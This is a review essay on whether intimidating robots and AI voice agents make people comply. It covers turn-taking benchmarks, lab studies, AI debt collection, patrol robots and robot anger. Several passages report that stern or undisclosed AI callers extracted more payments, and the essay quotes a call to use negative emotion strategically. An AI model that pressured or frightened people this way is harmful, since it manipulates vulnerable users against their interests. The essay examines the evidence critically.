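Developers of full-duplex models test turn-taking with standard sets of recordings. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes the widely used Full-Duplex-Bench, which counts how often a model starts talking when the user pauses, finishes or interrupts. It also counts how often the model takes over the conversation when it should only give backchannels, sounds such as "uh-huh" that show it is listening. Version 1.5 adds backchannels from the user, side conversations and background speech while the model is talking, and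 measures how long the model takes to stop and to start a new response.

These measurements cover some forms of pressure better than others.

| Form of pressure | Closest measurement |
|---|---|
| Interrupting | Share of the user's pauses in which the model starts talking |
| Refusing to yield | Seconds before the model stops when the user talks over it |
| Leaving a silence | Seconds before the model responds |
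| Repeating a request | None |

A model can respond reliably to interruptions but still talk during a speaker's pauses. *D2* (2026) describes a model that responded after 99.5% of interruptions, in about 0.4 seconds on average. But it stayed quiet in only 21.3% of the pauses in synthetic speech and started talking in the rest. A company that advertised only the 99.5% figure would make the model sound considerate.

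Newer benchmarks examine what happens around an interruption. *EchoChain* (2026) tests whether a model takes account of what the user said when interrupting. This is relevant to persistence because an agent that hears "I can't pay" and carries on with its script has ignored what the user said. According to *Instruct-FD* (2026), an earlier benchmark called FLEXI covers interruptions by the model itself, but mainly when safety is at stake.

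*Instruct-FD* tests whether models follow instructions about when to speak. A model that does this well could follow a hospital's instruction to give patients plenty of time, but it might follow a lender's instruction to interrupt customers just as well.

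## Whether intimidating behaviour makes people comply

People can feel uneasy about a machine without acting differently. For example, they felt less safe near the tall Spot but gave it no more room. The hospital and the lender care more about whether the patient gets up and the customer pays than about how either of them feels.

Psychologists call doing what someone asks "compliance" if the person was free to refuse. This includes a patient who could have stayed in the chair but went with the robot out of nervousness, though not one who went because the robot had blocked every other way out.

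### A short robot and a tall one

A fair test of size requires two robots that are otherwise identical. For *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) achieved this by building a wheeled service table from stackable modules. Forty-four students each did a ten-minute computer task. A researcher then told them the experiment was over and left to fetch their course credits. The table rolled in, stopped 110 cm from the student's armchair and offered a tablet with an invitation to answer 300 questions. It didn't speak, and the students could stop after any page of 25 questions.

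| | Short robot (95 cm) | Tall robot (132 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who picked up the tablet | 17 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| Average number of questions answered | 132.9 | 80.6 |
| Discomfort (1 to 9) | 1.87 | 2.74 |
| Competence (1 to 9) | 5.37 | 5.55 |

The tall robot made students less comfortable, and they helped it less. Both differences are right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), so a repeat of the experiment could easily fail to find them. The difference in how many students picked up the tablet was well within what chance alone could produce.

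The result also doesn't show that discomfort made anyone answer fewer questions. Students rated the robot after deciding how many questions to answer, and those who had answered a lot may have persuaded themselves that they liked it. The reasons they gave for their decisions were that they wanted to help or had an exam to study for, and none mentioned the robot's appearance. Faber and colleagues suggest that the short robot did well because people found it cute. If so, its cuteness may have increased the help it received, without discomfort reducing the help given to the tall one.

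Height may have a different effect when a person operates the robot. Faber and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rae and colleagues with telepresence robots, which let a remote operator talk through a screen on wheels. Operators had less authority when their robot was shorter than the person they were talking to.

### A robot in charge

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, varied a robot's authority by changing its role. Thirty-two volunteers did memory and attention tasks with the robot, Pepper. They gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter and they met no human. For the others, a human ran the experiment and introduced Pepper as a helper.

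The helper robot was more persuasive than the robot in charge. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the helper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women, while the robot in charge persuaded about 45% of women and 25% of men. Saunderson, who watched by camera, said most people were visibly uncomfortable for the first minute or two with a robot in charge.

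Only 16 people met the robot in charge, so the difference between men and women is based on very few of each. The difference may still matter for other research, such as a study by Ayaz and colleagues. They found that people took less advice from Pepper when it behaved badly, but all 50 participants were men, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*.

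Pepper also offered money for correct answers in one round and took money away for wrong answers in another. It was more persuasive when it offered rewards. This isn't quite a test of threats, because people lost money for being wrong whether or not they had listened to the robot.

Saunderson offers two explanations in University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*. People may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, just as they would ignore a stranger who started giving orders. Or they may feel threatened by the robot and push back. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Pepper's authority also came from its role rather than from a louder voice or a taller stance.

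### Reactance

Pushing back in this way is called reactance. According to a theory the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, when people believe they are free to choose and something puts pressure on that choice, they become motivated to get their freedom back. The simplest way is to do the opposite of what the pressure was meant to achieve.

Suppose a customer plans to pay an overdue bill this afternoon, but a phone agent calls first and asks, "Would you like to settle this today?" in a hard voice, stressing the last word. If the customer feels pushed, paying today seems like giving in, so they might wait until Friday to show that the decision is theirs. The call would then have delayed a payment that was going to arrive that afternoon.

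According to the theory, reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more and the pressure on it is greater. It also requires people to believe that they had the freedom. A patient who assumes that everyone in hospital has to do as they are told would not feel reactance. A frightening robot might therefore get a refusal from a confident patient and obedience from one who already feels powerless.

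### An authoritative voice

*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that an authoritative-sounding voice could be very persuasive. Thirty-six young adults in China used a website that read out product recommendations and factual claims in a synthetic female Mandarin voice. In one kind of task, they chose between several options, one of which the researchers were promoting. In the factual questions, the promoted option was false.

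The table shows how often people chose the promoted option when the voice was neutral, authoritative (firm, steady and low) or exaggeratedly authoritative.

| Task | Neutral | Authoritative | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 2.9% | 35.3% | 61.7% |
| Question answering | 22.7% | 77.3% | 76.4% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the change in shopping as an increase of 2,027.6%. That number is so large mainly because hardly anyone chose the product when the voice was neutral. The neutral rate of 2.9% is consistent with one choice in 34, in which case a second choice would have roughly halved the percentage increase. The rise of 59 percentage points describes the change better and is still very large for a change of voice.

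Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the text slightly to suit each voice, so the comparison did not vary delivery alone. In question answering, an emotional voice did at least as well as the authoritative one, raising selection from 27.2% to 81.8%, and a friendly voice raised it from 34.8% to 55.9%. People may have been drawn to whichever option sounded liveliest.

The authoritative voice also probably didn't frighten anyone. Its average pitch was 238 Hz, against 248 Hz for the neutral voice, and it was only about 1 dB louder. The friendly voice at normal strength was lower than both, at 225 Hz. One participant said that authority "conveys credibility", which is a reason to obey without being afraid. People follow a confident doctor's advice because they think she knows what she is talking about, and they would follow it if she left it in a note. Fear makes people comply by making refusal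 seem risky, but participants risked nothing by choosing the wrong shampoo on a test website.

Another voice, the urgent one, was closer to the phone agent's pressure. It was designed to be fast and slightly high, and to rush people into a decision. At normal strength it raised people's intention to buy from 3.50 to 3.74 on a seven-point scale, but when exaggerated it lowered it to 3.24. In question answering, the urgent voice reduced trust from 4.78 to 3.85. Twenty of the 36 participants strongly disliked it, and one fairly described reactance, saying that "when it became too intense, I developed a sense of resistance".

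### Gestures, threats and orders

Other laboratory experiments are often cited as evidence that a robot's delivery can make people comply. In 2012 Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu had a robot suggest changes to people's rankings of items for surviving in a desert. People accepted more of its suggestions when it used nonverbal cues, and bodily cues such as gaze and gesture had a larger effect than changes of voice. These cues suggested an engaged speaker rather than a menacing one, so the result mostly shows that delivery can affect compliance without frightening anyone.

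In a 2018 study, Spatola and colleagues had people do the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells out a different colour, while a humanoid robot was present. People did better if the robot had been contemptuous towards them in an earlier conversation. A threatening presence may make people concentrate, perhaps because they are monitoring it. But the robot hadn't asked them to do anything they didn't want to do, and it expressed its contempt partly in words.

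Obedience experiments come closer to the patient's situation, because they test whether people continue with something after saying they want to stop. Cormier and colleagues (2013) gave people a tedious task and had either a robot or a human urge them to continue. About half of the people urged by the robot continued despite their protests, and significantly more did so when urged by the human. Many of those who obeyed the robot felt they owed it to the researchers to continue. *Authoritative Robots* surveyed earlier designs and similarly found that a robot's authority usually came from a human, such as an experimenter who had introduced it.

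A robot's presence may have little effect unless the robot also encourages people to act. In *The robot made me do it* (2020), people did the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), weighing the risk of continuing against the possible payout. They took more risks when a robot encouraged them to, but not when it was merely present.

Fear can also increase compliance when people are afraid of something other than the robot. Faber and colleagues cite an experiment by Moshkina in which people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when its body language showed nervousness and fear. The robot's apparent fear made the danger more believable. A hospital robot that rushes at a patient gives them a reason to fear the robot instead, which may make them less willing to follow it.

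### AI debt collectors

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from debt collection, where people are reluctant to pay and real money is at stake. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls by a large online lender in China. Its AI and human callers both told late borrowers about the consequences of not paying and tried to get them to promise to pay.

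The lender used only AI to collect nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) and passed larger ones to human callers within six days, so Choi and colleagues could compare debts just below the limit with debts just above it. The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. AI called some borrowers for the first five days before people took over, and people called the others from the start.

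The table shows how far repayments fell short of those from borrowers whom people called, in percentage points of the original overdue amount.

| Time overdue | AI permanently | AI for the first five days only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | – | 12 |
| 10 days | – | 2 |
| About a month | 9 | 0.8 |
| A year | About 5 | Almost 0.8 |

On the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with an AI caller than with a human one, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower. Borrowers were also more likely to break a promise to an AI. Both kinds of caller explained the consequences of not paying, so fear of those consequences probably doesn't explain the difference. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to a machine and less ashamed of letting it down.

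Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, found something similar among 3,514 people in 11 European countries. Contact from a human made people feel more stigma than contact through AI and seemed to make them more likely to return a favour, but trust did not differ. Debt collection by AI may be easier on people partly because it is less effective.

The AI callers that Choi's team studied date from about 2021, and current systems are much better at conversation. One upgrade to those callers raised the share of debt they collected in the first five days by 3 percentage points. Newer systems might close more of the gap with human callers, particularly if borrowers can't tell they are talking to an AI. Choi's team cites earlier research by Luo and colleagues, in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient people did, but their success rate fell by 80% if they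 began by saying they were AI.

### Stern voices and real payments

The strongest evidence that pressure works comes from AI callers that didn't disclose they were AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised field experiments that Fang, Chang and colleagues ran with a loan collection firm, instructing human and AI callers to display positive or negative emotions. The AI followed these instructions more accurately. It outperformed people by 49 to 94% when it was positive towards borrowers who were slightly late and negative towards those who were repeatedly late, but did worse than people when the emotions were reversed.

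The AI's advantage over people was also larger when the suitable emotion was negative. Human callers may find it unpleasant to be stern all day, while software can keep it up indefinitely. Fang and colleagues recommend using negative emotion "strategically to boost compliance and efficiency". But a negative emotion could be disappointment as well as anger, and a disappointed voice isn't necessarily intimidating. The comparison with human callers also mixes how well a negative tone works with how consistently each kind of caller can produce it.

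A gentler voice seems to work better early in debt collection. *Does Bot Gender Matter?*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, analysed 5,136 calls that AI agents made to credit card customers a day or two after a missed payment. Female voices increased the odds of a promise to pay by 28.3%. If half of customers would have promised anyway, about 56% would promise with a female voice. Customers interrupted female voices less and used fewer negative words with them, which Guo and colleagues take as signs of lower tension. The advantage was larger with customers who were uncooperative from the start.

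Male and female voices used the same scripts within each line of business, so the comparison comes close to holding the wording constant. However, the companies didn't assign the voices at random. Guo's team also measured promises, and borrowers in Choi's study often broke promises they had made to an AI. The female voices still did better after adjusting for pitch, loudness and speed, so the effect may come from stereotypes about women rather than from how soft the voices were.

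Salient reports that an apologetic voice increased completed payments by 22% and reduced hang-ups by 17% in a test of 6,600 collection calls with identical scripts. The company is reporting on its own voice agents, so the result deserves less weight, but it is consistent with Guo's results.

A stern tone is not always a disadvantage. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls. Gentle and stern tones both persuaded more customers than a coquettish one, and no voice was best for everyone. Statements also worked better than questions, so a company that cared only about persuasion might tell customers to pay rather than ask whether they would like to.

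### Fear, anger and shame

These experiments rarely measure fear itself, but *Carrots or sticks in debt collection services?* attempts to. It used software to detect emotions in recordings of 3,204 calls from human collectors to people who had never been late before. Warnings about social consequences led to faster repayment, mainly by arousing fear. Moral appeals also worked, mainly by making people happy. Legal warnings backfired because they made people angry, so a collector who tries to frighten someone may anger them instead.

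Shaming borrowers can also backfire. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Angry Borrowers*, compared late borrowers whom collectors had socially shamed with similar ones whom the collectors had been too busy to pursue. Shaming substantially increased defaults, which Liao and colleagues interpret as retaliation. This is compatible with the finding that social warnings speed up repayment, because borrowers who have already been shamed have less embarrassment left to avoid by paying.

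Both findings concern what collectors said or did as well as how they sounded, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of voice alone. A frightening voice would probably have the same problem, though. Customers may pay to end their anxiety about what comes next, but they may also get angry and hang up.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from treating authority, dominance and fear as the same thing. Unsurprisingly, people accepted more advice from Zhang's authoritative voice, which seemed knowledgeable, and less from Saunderson's authoritative robot, which had simply been put in charge. We can't infer much from either result about whether people comply with a robot that makes them afraid of being hurt.

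Whether intimidation makes people comply also depends on the request. Fear generally makes people want to get away from whatever frightens them, so it gives them a reason to obey a robot that tells them to leave an area. "Please come with me now" requires the patient to stay close to the robot, so fear gives them a reason to refuse as well as a reason to obey. The phone agent's customer can escape by paying or by hanging up, and only paying helps the lender.

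Finally, most of the people who resisted had little to lose by doing so. Faber's students could ignore a table, and Saunderson's volunteers could keep their first answer. *Angry Borrowers* suggests that people with more to lose may respond differently. Borrowers who needed the lender were less inclined to retaliate against shaming than those with better access to credit elsewhere. Intimidation could therefore fail on average across all customers but still work on a minority, who would tend to be the people with the fewest alternatives.

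### What people do later

A machine can get people to comply at first but make them less cooperative later. In Choi's randomised experiment, people took over from the AI after five days and soon recovered most of the missing money. But borrowers the AI had called were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late on each of the next 12 monthly payments. Among 100 borrowers with all 12 payments still to make, that would mean 12 to 24 extra late payments.

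This was a reaction to AI callers in general, and nobody had told the callers to be menacing. But it shows that a few phone calls can affect people's behaviour for a year. A lender that tested a harsh voice for a week and counted only the payments received would miss any such effect, and might conclude that the voice worked.

People don't necessarily learn to resist through repeated exposure. Over the session, Zhang's participants got better at noticing changes in the voice, but the voices continued to influence them. The session lasted only about half an hour, plus an interview, so the study can't show what would happen after months of calls.

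A patient intimidated by a hospital robot might go for today's scan but find a reason to miss the next one. They might also avoid the robot in the corridor or ask for a nurse every time. There is little evidence about this, because most robot experiments last an hour or less and don't follow participants afterwards.

### Children, older people and patients

The laboratory evidence comes mostly from young adults. The students in Faber's study were 23.6 years old on average, Zhang's participants were 22.6, and the oldest person in Saunderson's experiment was 41. People who are younger, older or ill may find it harder to refuse a machine.

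Children seem to be more easily influenced than adults. In 2018 Vollmer and colleagues asked people to make simple visual judgments after a group of small robots had given wrong answers. Adults resisted the robots, but children aged seven to nine tended to go along with them. The robots weren't threatening, and the children may have thought the robots' answers were right. Even so, children who don't contradict robots like these are unlikely to refuse one that is large and loud.

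Older people may comply without being happy about it. Nejat told Popular Science that older adults in care homes and hospitals often do everything a robot asks, then say that they enjoyed it but that the robot isn't for them. She thinks they don't like to admit that they need help. Some may also be too polite to refuse. Either way, their compliance doesn't reliably show how they feel about the robot, and a frightened person might behave in much the same way.

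Patients have several reasons to obey even a robot they dislike. The hospital robot gets its authority from the staff, as the robots in the experiments got theirs from the experimenters, and a patient may assume that a nurse sent it. Patients may fear that refusing would delay their treatment or start an argument with people they depend on. They may also not know that they are allowed to refuse, in which case, by Brehm's theory, they would feel less reactance and be less inclined to resist. The results with students therefore don't show that frightened patients would refuse.

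If a patient goes for the scan out of fear, the hospital can't treat that as agreement to have it. Faden, Beauchamp and King saw the same difficulty in the patient who took a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor. A staff member would need to ask again, preferably after the robot has left the room.

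## Robots built to deter or warn people off

Fear works better for making people stop, back off or leave than for making them follow a robot, so some designers want their robots to be unsettling.

Security companies want patrol robots to deter thieves, and police want machines that can confront a dangerous suspect. An evacuation robot has to get people moving before there is time to explain. Robots that clean or deliver in public places need some way to stop people from blocking or shoving them.

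An evacuation robot's flashing lights and waving arms warn people as a fire alarm does, so the robot itself doesn't need to be frightening. A patrol robot deters an intruder only if the intruder worries about the robot or about whoever is watching through its cameras.

### Robot guards

People often obey a guard robot that isn't designed to frighten them. For *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot*, Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues (2024) dressed a robot in a guard's uniform and had it manage the queue for a train ride at a children's event. Over ten days it served 2,486 visitors and politely corrected people who stood in the wrong place or didn't move up. They did as it asked in 52 of 54 cases.

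Obeying hardly inconvenienced these visitors, and some said they would obey to set an example for their children. But of 73 visitors whom the robot hadn't corrected, 43 expected a robot's telling-off to be easier to accept than a human's, often because a robot has no emotions. A robot that acted angry would lose this advantage.

Even the polite robot scared a few people. Some toddlers avoided it. The researchers interviewed six visitors whom the robot had corrected, and one said he felt pressured and scared, partly because he couldn't guess what it would say next.

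A robot can deter people more effectively by approaching them slightly more assertively. For *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019), Mizumaru and colleagues recorded how a guard walked up to people. The guard moved at 1.3 m/s to tell someone off and at 1.1 m/s when being friendly, and took a short cut at the end of the telling-off approach. The researchers then had a robot confront pedestrians who were using their phones. Significantly more of them gave way when the robot copied the telling-off approach than when it copied the friendly one. Because the two approaches differ so little, the faster one may have made the robot look purposeful without frightening anyone.

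Other people ignore robot guards because they don't expect any consequences, so even a robot that makes people uneasy may have no authority over them. Edirisinghe and colleagues describe work by Forlizzi and colleagues in which people who felt a robot was monitoring them judged it less capable than a human and thought they could get away with misbehaving. Edirisinghe and colleagues also cite Jois and Wagner, who found that people liked a punishing robot less and felt less safe around it.

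A robot may also gain compliance without seeming more powerful. In an online experiment with 942 people, *Authoritative Robots* found that a robot whose behaviour implied an authoritative presence got more compliance, even though people thought it had less authority.

### Patrol robots on duty

Urakami and Seaborn described the Knightscope K5, one of the best-known patrol robots, as sturdy and intimidating. Police in Dublin, Ohio, tried one out. The city nicknamed it DubBot and had it patrol a parking garage from July 2025. The Russian technology site Ferra.ru, in *Робота-полицейского Dubbot уволили. Он не поймал ни одного преступника* (2026), describes it as shaped like a traffic cone, just over 1.5 m tall and about 180 kg, with all-round cameras and an emergency call button.

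The Dublin Police Department's trial of the robot DubBot ended on 12 May 2026, according to *Dublin Police Department Fires DubBot After No Results* (Supreme, 2026). *Ohio robot cop retires after zero arrests* (Knutsson, 2026) reported that the robot had cost more than $67,000 and had led to no arrests, tickets or criminal cases. A police spokesperson said it had fallen short of expectations.

Arrests are an odd measure of a deterrent, because a robot that scared away every thief wouldn't lead to any. But the lack of arrests doesn't show that DubBot deterred anyone. To find out whether it did, the city would have to compare crime in the garage with crime in similar garages that had no robot.

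Police elsewhere use patrol robots mainly to see what is happening. In DeKalb County, Georgia, officers who receive an alert can access robots through the department's Real Time Crime Center, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robots join DeKalb County police in crime-fighting efforts* (2026). An intruder there has reason to worry that officers may be watching, whatever the robot looks like.

Much of the public criticism is also about being watched. Guariglia (2021) called one such machine "a robot snitch that looks like a rolling trash can" in *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

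Patrol robots remain fairly rare. The news organisation Proof News found at least 21 systems deployed across the United States in the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). Companies are still trying to sell them. One startup is offering robot dogs as the next step in security for apartment complexes, according to Moran's *Startup wants robot dogs to take a bite out of crime* (2026). Knightscope is planning a new model, the K7, and combining its robots with human guards, according to Bosch's *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* (2026).

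A patrol robot doesn't have to look menacing. *Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023) describes office robots about as tall as DubBot that glided along the hallways at walking pace and told jokes. This design seems a better choice than a menacing one for an apartment complex, where nearly everyone who meets the robot is a resident.

### Three kinds of anger

Robots in public places sometimes need to protect themselves, because people block, push or shout at them. Earlier researchers tried having robots appeal for pity or politely ask people to stop, without much success. Running away reduced the abuse, but the robot couldn't work while escaping.

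Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, tried using a robot's expressions of anger to deter abuse. They showed ten members of their laboratory videos of real robot abuse and asked how they would react in the robot's place. They designed three kinds of anger based on the answers and on role-plays in which colleagues acted angry.

| Anger | Movement | Voice | Words |
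|---|---|---|---|
| Furious | Turns left and right on the spot, swings an arm as if shaking someone off | Louder, faster, higher | "Get out of the way, now!" |
| Quiet | Looks down, swings an arm as if clenching a fist | Louder, lower | "I am really getting angry, do not bother me!" |
| Scolding | Points and makes lecturing gestures | Slightly louder | A lecture about how bullying feels to the victim |

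The robot's software kept an anger score from 0 to 100, which rose by 2 points for every second that someone blocked the robot and fell by half a point for every second that nobody did. The robot showed mild anger at 65 and strong anger at 95. A child who stood in its way would see mild anger after about 33 seconds and strong anger after about 48. If the child left when the score was at its maximum, the robot would take 70 seconds to stop showing anger.

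In an online survey, 112 adults watched videos of the three angry robots and a calm one. They rated all three as angrier than the calm robot, and the furious and quiet robots as less intelligent than the other two.

Nishiwaki and colleagues then tested the robots on 23 Japanese children aged seven to nine. Between sessions of arithmetic, each child had four six-minute breaks in a room where a robot was driving back and forth. The researchers used the same robot every time but changed its hat, name tag and behaviour. A student working with the researchers showed the child how to block the robot, invited the child to try, and then moved to a corner.

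Only furious anger detectably reduced how often children blocked the robot. Left to themselves, children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times, or 37% less often. No kind of anger significantly reduced the total time they spent in the robot's way.

The researchers suspect that furious anger worked because it was scary, but they didn't measure fear directly. In interviews afterwards, nine children called the furious robot scary, compared with seven for the scolding robot, five for the quiet one and none for the calm one. The furious voice was loud and high, while the quiet anger was loud and low. This fits Anikin and colleagues' finding that higher-pitched yells sounded more intimidating, but the words and gestures changed too, so the effect may not have come from the voice.

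A robot's anger can also make blocking it more fun. Thirteen children said they were curious about or amused by the robots' behaviour, and one said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say". A child who wanted to hear the angriest lines had to stand in the way for most of a minute, which may help explain why the total time didn't fall.

It is hard to say whether this was abuse, since the student's invitation came from an adult and showed the children that blocking the robot was allowed. Nishiwaki and colleagues reply that children outside the lab also tend to start blocking a robot after seeing someone else do it. But they tested one child at a time, and groups may be harder to deter. Each child also met the furious robot for only six minutes, so its effect might wear off once children learn that nothing happens after the shouting.

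### Robots against a simulated school shooter

Police have begun to use robots against dangerous people. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg and Wagner, 2025) mentions a 275-pound spherical robot in China that can pursue suspects at up to 22 miles per hour. It also mentions a robot dog that American police have tested, with some promise in hostage situations.

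One experiment tested whether a robot could slow down a gunman. In it, 150 men from a university, with an average age of 23.5, played a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible. For 120 of the men, two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the way.

An "aggressive" robot raced to where a program predicted the shooter would be in five seconds. A "passive" one followed the shooter from five metres away. Some robots only drove, some also had flashing lights and a siren, and some added puffs of smoke. Each row of the table covers 30 men.

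| Robots | Average number of victims | Share of time spent looking at the robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | – |
| Aggressive, driving only | 32.1 | 9.6% |
| Aggressive, lights and siren | 29.2 | 12.9% |
| Aggressive, lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 | 10.1% |
| Passive, lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 | 3.5% |

The aggressive robots with smoke reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robots. Smoke seems to account for most of the reduction. Adding it to the lights and siren cut the number of victims by 36%, while the lights and siren alone made no significant difference. With smoke, the aggressive approach led to 24% fewer victims than the passive one, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

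Smoke hides people from a shooter whether or not he is afraid, so the experiment provides little evidence about intimidation. The closest test was the group with robots that only approached, where the result was 9% lower than in the group without robots. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The players also knew the robot couldn't hurt them. McClurg and Wagner defend their method by pointing to earlier work in which people playing this role fired about as many shots as real school shooters, with similar accuracy and numbers of victims. That similarity doesn't show a real shooter would react to a robot the same way. Their simulated robots had perfect sensors and never faced a shooter who had learned to ignore them. The experiment also didn't measure whether smoke would slow pupils trying to escape.

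### The case for permitting it

The best argument for a threatening display is that it may make force unnecessary. If a burglar leaves because a robot sounds a siren and approaches quickly, nobody has to physically restrain the burglar.

Human guards already intimidate people without threatening them. They wear uniforms, stand in doorways and walk faster towards people they mean to tell off, and most people accept this as part of the job. Nishiwaki and colleagues draw a similar comparison with animals, since we expect a dog to get angry if someone keeps poking it. Designers already give robots other emotions, so it isn't obvious why they should leave out anger.

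They also argue that stopping robot abuse can protect people. A robot that is pushed hard could fall over and hurt someone, and children who get used to bullying a robot at school might become more willing to bully each other.

### The case against

A display that frightens an intruder will frighten other people too. In March 2026, a remotely controlled humanoid about 132 cm tall approached a woman in her 70s from behind on a street in Macau, according to Asiae's *It Snuck Up Behind an Elderly Woman*. She protested that her heart was pounding and asked why it was doing this. The robot raised both arms, and she ended up in hospital. A robot designed to look threatening could do more harm than this one, which wasn't a guard robot and whose operator may even have meant the gesture as a surrender.

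Police took the robot away, but it couldn't explain itself or apologise. The comparison with human guards is weakest here, because a guard who scares the wrong person can see the mistake, back down and apologise, and the person can ask for the guard's name. Nishiwaki and colleagues ask who would be responsible if an angry robot frightened a child too much, but they don't answer the question.

The same machine may also have other jobs. McClurg and Wagner imagine that in an emergency, schools would activate robots they already had for tasks such as cleaning. Pupils might find it hard to relax around the cleaning robot afterwards. If the hospital robot spent its nights keeping intruders out of the drug storeroom by spreading its arms and shouting, a patient who had seen this would probably hear "Please come with me now" differently the next morning.

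Some people would reject robot anger even if nothing else stopped the abuse. Nishiwaki and colleagues also describe this view, which holds that parents and schools should teach children to leave robots alone, as they teach them not to mistreat animals.

### Where the two sides could agree

Both sides could probably accept that a robot should threaten someone only when they are doing something they have no right to do, and only after a calm request has failed. Nishiwaki and colleagues suggest much the same for children who block robots. This rule would forbid frightening the patient, who is entitled to refuse the scan, or the phone agent's customer, who is entitled to say "not today". If a customer becomes abusive, the phone agent can end the call.

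The person should also be able to stop the display by backing off, so the robot should leave them a way out and calm down at once when they do. The robot in the experiment with children took over a minute to calm down, and it kept a single anger score for everyone. In a public place, a child who wandered into its path just after someone else had blocked it could face a furious display within seconds.

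Having a human check each target would partly address the worry about bystanders and responsibility. The queue robot asked its operator to confirm 101 apparent cases of misbehaviour, and the operator rejected 39 as false alarms. Without that check, nearly two in five of its reprimands would have gone to people who had done nothing wrong, which matters more when the reprimand is a siren. A name and phone number on the robot would also give a frightened bystander someone to complain to.

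Supporters should have to show that a threatening robot works better than a polite one, and the evidence for this is weak so far. If they can show this, opponents might accept a siren in a burning building or smoke in front of a gunman, because lives are at stake. They would have more reason to object to a delivery robot that shouts at a seven-year-old, since the robot could drive away and deliver the parcel late.

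## Writing limits on nonverbal behaviour

People can easily agree that a robot should ask calmly before it raises its voice, or that it should leave people a way out, but it is harder to write such limits so that a machine can follow them or a court can enforce them. AI developers have mostly written their limits in plain language, roboticists have written formulas, and lawmakers have placed duties on the companies that make and use the machines.

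### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of an AI model's prompt. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI models write the rules. They started with everyday scenes of homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people wearing cameras. One model suggested a change that would make a scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the scene to match. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones.

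The researchers tried several ways of combining these rules. The best method went through them one at a time and added a rule only if the list didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict. One resulting list includes a rule to avoid causing people "harm, distress, or confusion". A longer list, which a model summarised from 765 rules, includes "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans" and a rule against swinging an arm at high speed near anyone.

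A model can also amend the rules automatically. It invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, adds wording to deal with it, and repeats the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended version allows for minimising harm. Amendments raised one constitution's agreement with human judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best constitution reached 84.3%. After about ten rounds, though, the rules tended to become general and wordy. Such rules may help with ethical dilemmas, but a rule about minimising harm gives an engineer less guidance than one about swinging an arm.

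The 84.3% figure measures whether a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. One test instruction has a recycling robot ignore a child who is watching it and keep crushing trash. The hospital robot's instruction might be "Go to the patient in the chair and ask her to come for her scan", which no sensible constitution would forbid. The calm robot and the frightening one would both be following that instruction, and would differ only in how the controller carries it out after the check is over.

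Sermanet and colleagues intend their constitutions for research and say people should review and edit any constitution before using it. They also sketch a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reaches the robot's body, but they haven't built the full system. The safety brain would need a way to inspect speeds and distances as well as sentences.

### From "slowly" to metres per second

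Before a controller can apply a word like "slowly", someone has to choose a number for it or train a model to output one. The table shows how an engineer might translate the rules for the hospital robot, using illustrative numbers.

| Words in the rule | What the engineer has to decide | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Near humans" | How near, and measured from which part of the robot? | Within 5 m of its foremost part |
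| "Slowly" | How fast at each distance? | No faster than (distance − 2 m) ÷ 3 s |
| "Predictably" | What would surprise someone? | Speeding up or braking harder than 0.4 m/s² |
| "Distress" | How would the robot detect it? | It stops if the person says "stop" or pulls away |

Under the second rule, the robot may approach at 1 m/s when it is 5 m from the patient, 0.5 m/s at 3.5 m and 0.2 m/s at 2.6 m. It stops 2 m away, and the time to contact never falls below five seconds. The robot takes about 12 seconds to get within 5 cm of its stopping point, compared with 3 seconds at a steady 1 m/s. If it fetches 40 patients a day, the slower approach adds about six minutes in total, which seems a small delay.

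The last row of the table is the least satisfactory because a frightened patient may sit still and say nothing, and Kushina and colleagues' best model for recognising discomfort from people's eyes was too inaccurate to rely on. An engineer can therefore limit some known causes of distress without being able to tell whether the patient is distressed.

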